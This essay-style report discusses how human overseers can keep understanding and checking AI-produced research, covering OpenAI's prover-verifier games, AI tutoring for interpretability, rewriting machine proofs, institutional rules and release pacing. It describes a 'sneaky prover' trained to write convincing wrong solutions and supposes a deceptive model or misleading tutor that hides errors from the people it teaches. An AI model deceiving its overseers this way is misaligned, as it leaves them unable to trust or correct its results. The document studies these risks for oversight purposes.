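A team can find out whether its members are becoming better judges or more dependent by asking what they could still explain, check and build without the AI. Heidari and Mohseni raise the same worry about their oracle, since a world that relied on it could not carry on without it.

The team with the unexplained sabotage detector could test what its members can explain by having them write down which faults the detector will miss in a new kind of program, then running the detector on it. It could test what they can check by having them read ten AI-written research papers without help, after an outsider has planted faults in some of them. It could test what they can build by giving them two weeks to make a simpler detector of their own. If theirs caught six faults in ten, it would be worse than the AI's,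 but they would know how to repair it.

Overseers' abilities should be compared with what they could do before they had the AI. A team that takes three times as long without AI may still have become a better judge, if it now finds faults that it would once have missed. Leike mentions an informal poll in which alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. The poll shows how useful the managers find the tools, but it doesn't show whether the staff could still do the work without them.

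People told to work without AI may use it anyway, as some did in Shen and Tamkin's trial runs, so the test may take some effort to run properly. A team might also ask to use another company's AI. Using it would show that the team doesn't depend on one particular system, but the second system may miss the same faults as the first, so the team should check for this.

Overseers may have to judge an AI system's results without its help and without warning. They are most likely to withdraw a system when they find a reason to distrust it, and they would then have to work out which of its earlier results were still safe to use.

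## Ways of keeping people able to understand

When overseers have to withdraw an AI system without warning, they can rely only on what they already understand. Researchers have proposed building that understanding in advance by training AI systems to write more clearly, having them teach, rewriting their proofs, changing the rules of research institutions and releasing results more slowly. Researchers have directly tested only the training for clear writing, in experiments that used school arithmetic.

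### Training a model to write solutions people can check

Training a model only to get right answers can make its solutions harder to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues saw this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). As training went on, the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimized ones.

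The researchers' remedy was a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges them. The verifier had typically used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers collect right and wrong solutions to problems with known answers, and train the verifier to tell them apart.
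2. They train the prover in two roles. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that convince it.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with others to the same problem. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions and the verifier scores them 3, 2, 1 and −2. The average is 1, so the first solution is 2 points above average and the second is 1 point above. If the first is correct and the second is wrong, the prover earns 2 for the first and loses 1 for the second, which was a convincing mistake. Any solution at or below the average loses 1, even if it is correct, so the prover has to be clear as well as right. The sneaky prover would instead lose 2 for the first solution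 and earn 1 for the second.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9, then claimed that 5 times 9 is 36. After three rounds, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in the second solution is all correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

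Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the original model. But it gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of 60 percent for the prover and 80 percent for the model trained for correctness. The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed.

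Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than usual, and when it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The method also needs known answers, which researchers seldom have for the results they most want to check. The contractors only had to find errors, which Kirchner and colleagues distinguish from explaining how the model reached its answer. A contractor who correctly accepts 45 as the father's age may not have learned anything that helps with the next problem.

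Later researchers have tried to improve the game. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025) argues that the version Kirchner's team used has important theoretical limitations. Kim and Lee removed most of the loss of accuracy by training a solver only to be right, then training a second model, a translator, to turn its solutions into a form a small verifier could check. The solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right alone and 56.9 percent with the translator. A single model trained by a method similar to the 2024 one got 22.3 percent. Kim and Lee suspect that this model did badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

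The translations were not tested on people. A translation counted as faithful if it had the same final answer as the original, as 99.8 percent did, so it could count as faithful and still use a different argument. That seems to have happened with the English and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A reader who understands the translation has a good argument for the answer but may know nothing about how the solver found it.

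Since 2024, frontier models have written much more reasoning before they answer. Some of it is in odd shorthand, and companies often show users only a summary.

### Having the model teach

A good teacher notices what a particular student has misunderstood, instead of giving every student the same clear solution. Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on the study that taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, wants language models to teach this way. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes long conversations in which the model tracks what the user knows and offers help before the user asks. The user should then better understand what the model knows and how it will behave.

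The main example is an imaginary chess tutor. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, and set puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. It could give a new concept an invented name, because existing chess terms might mislead. The player could ask questions, which the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study could not do.

To test whether the player has learned the concept, researchers would show the player new positions, ask whether the concept applies to each, and compare the answers with the model's. If they couldn't extract the concept from the model, they could check whether the player's tournament rating improved.

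Such a test may show that someone has learned about the model without learning about the world. Suppose a woman talks to a model about how it judges writing, then guesses which of two texts it will rate higher. She is right 60 times out of 100 before the conversation and 85 times afterwards, because she has found out that the model gives flowery language high ratings. She may be no better at judging writing, but this knowledge would be very useful to an overseer who has to predict the model's behaviour.

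Kim and colleagues report no trial of their proposal. The closest evidence comes from the studies of grandmasters, Turkish school students and programmers described earlier, which measured what people could do without AI afterwards. None of these studies tested a tutor that kept a record of what each student had misunderstood.

A proper trial would be expensive, because every conversation is different and requires a real person. Kim and colleagues suggest using other language models as stand-in students during development, though that can't show what a person would learn. Another problem is that models often can't explain their own behavior, much as a native speaker can use a grammatical rule without being able to state it. A conversation also leaves nothing for other people to criticize, so Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a report at the end.

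They concede that a deceptive model could mislead the people it teaches, and where the stakes are high they recommend methods that examine a model's internals directly. They also suggest combining these methods with conversation. Researchers could question a model while switching parts of it off, as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations, and check whether its explanations match what happens.

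### Rewriting machine proofs

Mathematicians already have thousands of pages of AI-written proofs that need explaining. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, compares explaining them to making sense of an unfamiliar computer program, the subject of his doctoral thesis in the 1980s. He studied programmers thinking aloud while working on code, and built a system that replaced familiar patterns in a program with calls to named library routines. He hoped the result would be easier to understand because it was shorter and used ideas people already knew.

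Letovsky proposes measuring a proof in the same way, by its length once the reader has a shared library of definitions and theorems. Stating a repeated argument once, as a lemma, also shortens a proof. Suppose a 10,000-line proof contains the same 100-line argument forty times, each time with different numbers. The forty copies take up 4,000 lines. The lemma and forty one-line references to it take 140, so the proof shrinks to 6,140 lines. The reader also learns that forty steps that looked different use the same argument.

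He admits that many people doubt size is all that matters. Lean users can prove the theorem about sums of odd numbers in a few lines of algebra, but shortening those lines won't produce the picture of dots that explains the theorem. Also, a proof that relies heavily on a library is short only for people who know that library. Finding repetitions is a good way to start rewriting a proof, but someone still has to decide which ideas the reader needs to see.

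AI systems can do much of the rewriting, though mathematicians disagree about how well. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), who uses them a great deal in his research at Université Paris Cité, finds that they spend several paragraphs on elementary details and hide the key point "in a turn of phrase". He also warns that polishing can make a gap harder to notice, such as an extra assumption that has slipped in. He often has two or three other models look for faults before he reads an argument himself, but he doesn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because they make similar errors.

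Idrissi argues that somebody has to connect and explain the new results, and that this work takes time and recognition. Universities usually give more credit for proving a new theorem than for clearly explaining someone else's. This makes even less sense when the theorem comes from an AI system, which has no career to advance.

After OpenAI approached some mathematicians about an advisory board, a group of nine, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, set up an independent one. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) offers unpaid advice to any AI company. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group urged companies to publish results promptly, name the model, disclose the prompts and computing power they used, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing.

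OpenAI followed some of this advice in its October release. It set up procedures for revising and citing the papers, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it promised better citations and exposition in future. But it ignored some of the group's suggestions and gave no computing times for individual problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Prompts and computing times would help people judge what the model can do, but they wouldn't explain why any theorem is true.

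A fuller record of the research might help more. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (Samsonau, 2026) argues that scientists should publish their whole process, including dead ends and changes of mind, as open-source programmers do with code. Other people could then see where a decision went wrong and continue from the step before it. The paper argues by analogy and doesn't test the idea. Nobody could read everything the Navier–Stokes agents wrote, but people could search it for answers to specific questions, such as whether any agent had tried to do without the outside force and why it gave up.

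### Rules for using results nobody understands

Heidari and Mohseni propose rules for the institutions that fund, publish and teach research. They start with a two-part test for delegating a task to AI. First, the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. By this test, researchers can usually let AI reproduce a result they already understand, but they can't let it interpret a new one for them.

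They add four rules for results that are verified but not understood:

- A paper that reports such a result says whether anyone can explain it.
- Anyone whose argument relies on the result says so.
- Funders pay for the work of explaining it, and universities give credit for that work.
- Researchers start with results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, results that many others depend on, and results that bear on what people should pursue.

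Suppose an AI system discovers that adding three cheap chemicals to concrete stops the steel inside it from rusting. Six laboratories confirm this in accelerated tests on fresh concrete, but nobody knows why it works. The labelling rule requires the paper to include a statement that the result is unexplained. A year later, an engineer uses the finding to design a lighter bridge, which needs less concrete to protect the steel. The dependence rule requires her to state that her design relies on an unexplained result. Because bridges are expensive and stand for a century, the funder pays chemists to explain this finding before less consequential ones, such as a way to make paint slightly brighter.

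Suppose the chemists find that the additives form a protective film that survives only in strongly alkaline surroundings. Concrete slowly becomes less alkaline as it absorbs carbon dioxide from the air, so the film should fail after some decades. The accelerated tests would have missed this because they used fresh concrete. Because engineers had declared that they relied on the result, the authorities can find and inspect the affected bridges.

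The rules allow people to use the additives before anyone can explain them, just as doctors use lithium. Heidari and Mohseni reserve an exception for emergencies so urgent that the research itself has to skip the work of understanding. If a flood of salt water had left hundreds of bridges in danger of collapse, a government might want an AI system to run all the experiments and interpret them alone. Heidari and Mohseni would allow this on four conditions:

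- The stakes are exceptional.
- The people affected, or their legitimate representatives, decide democratically to suspend the requirement.
- The researchers disclose the suspension.
- Explaining the results gets priority afterwards.

People would still decide what the research was for.

Heidari and Mohseni want junior researchers to learn research by choosing questions, reading the central literature, running their methods and interpreting results without AI until senior colleagues judge them competent. Universities cannot see what students do at home, so they would test these skills directly. For example, examiners might watch a doctoral student in corrosion analyse new measurements and criticize a paper she has not read before.

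These rules have drawbacks, which Heidari and Mohseni accept. Money spent explaining results that already work can't be spent finding new ones, and students who work unaided will publish less at first. Nobody has tested whether the rules work. Labels are easy to add, but researchers might fill them in carelessly, as they do other checkboxes on submission forms. AI companies can also publish outside journals, where the rules don't apply.

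Readers can quickly become confused about a result's status even when no one means to mislead them. Engadget described OpenAI's October results as confirmed by its advisory group. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them, which fits better with the group's stated purpose of giving advice. A label on each paper would have let readers check for themselves.

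### Slowing down to the speed of the readers

Even well-funded readers need time to understand AI-produced papers. If an expert needed two weeks per paper, one person would need about thirty years to understand all 722 of OpenAI's papers. A hundred experts would need more than three months, assuming that each paper went to someone in the right field. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model on August 28. It released the papers less than six weeks later.

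Heidari and Mohseni believe that releasing results faster than the community can examine them impedes understanding. An obvious remedy is for companies to release only as many results as people can absorb. If a hundred experts can examine fifty papers a week, a company could publish fifty a week.

But AGMAI asked companies to publish promptly, and holding results back has drawbacks of its own. A student might spend three years on a problem that a company has already solved, and nobody outside the company can check a proof it hasn't published. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved more than a hundred open problems but didn't say which ones, and some mathematicians complained.

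A company could meet both demands by publishing all its proofs at once as unexplained results, then presenting each one as a finished paper only when someone was ready to answer questions about it. Mathematicians could look at everything and would know where to start. It wouldn't reduce the number of unexplained results. To do that, the company would have to run its model on fewer problems or put more of its computing power into explaining the answers it already had.

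Competition makes companies reluctant to do either. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have used difficult mathematics to market their models. If a company spends six months making a proof readable, a rival may publish an unreadable one first.

A dated record could reduce this pressure. A company could publish a digital fingerprint of its proof, a short code computed from the file, and later show that it had the whole proof on that date. Mathematicians would then have to credit whoever had the proof first, even if a rival published sooner. But a fingerprint can't protect a company that waits to start the work, so rivals would still race to find results unless they agreed not to.

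The harm from delay also depends on the result. Few people will suffer if a theorem about prime numbers is published a year later. Doctors can prescribe a drug before anyone has explained how it works, so delaying the papers needn't delay treatment. In alignment research, a company might reasonably use an unexplained method immediately to stop a released model from leaking private data, since it can measure the leaks and remove the method if it fails. It has much more reason to wait before accepting an AI-made argument that a far more powerful model is safe to release.

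### Catching a convincing but false explanation

Suppose the AI system that discovered the concrete additives had also explained how they work, but wrongly attributed the film that protects the steel to the first additive instead of the second. The explanation would read well, and it would fit all six laboratories' tests because every test used all three additives.

A verifier trained in a prover–verifier game might catch the mistake if it had seen a similar one. Researchers could train it on true and false explanations of kinds of rust that chemists already understand, and give people the same explanations to measure how often they are fooled. But for a new finding, nobody has the right answer to train on, and explanations that fool the verifier may also fool people.

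If the AI had taught its explanation to a chemist, she would expect the steel to rust when she left out the first additive. An experiment would show that it doesn't. This test works only if she or somebody other than the AI chooses the experiment, because a misleading tutor could give her a hundred practice questions about concrete with all three additives, and she would get every one right without finding the error.

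A mathematician rewriting a proof can do something similar in Lean. If an explanation claims that the proof works because a certain number is prime, she can delete that assumption from the code and see whether Lean still accepts the proof. If it does, the explanation is wrong. If Lean rejects the proof, the assumption is needed somewhere, but perhaps only for a minor step, so she still has to find out where.

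Under Heidari and Mohseni's rules, a false explanation could do more damage than no explanation, because once researchers label the additives understood, chemists lose their funding to study them. Examiners could expose the error by asking what happens if an additive is left out, unless they had all learned the subject from the same AI system. Funders could therefore pay people to re-examine a random sample of the findings that others claim to understand.

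Slowing down would give people more time to run these tests, but it wouldn't reveal the error by itself. If engineers spent a year reading the AI's explanation before using the additives, they would probably become more confident and still be wrong about which additive protects the steel.
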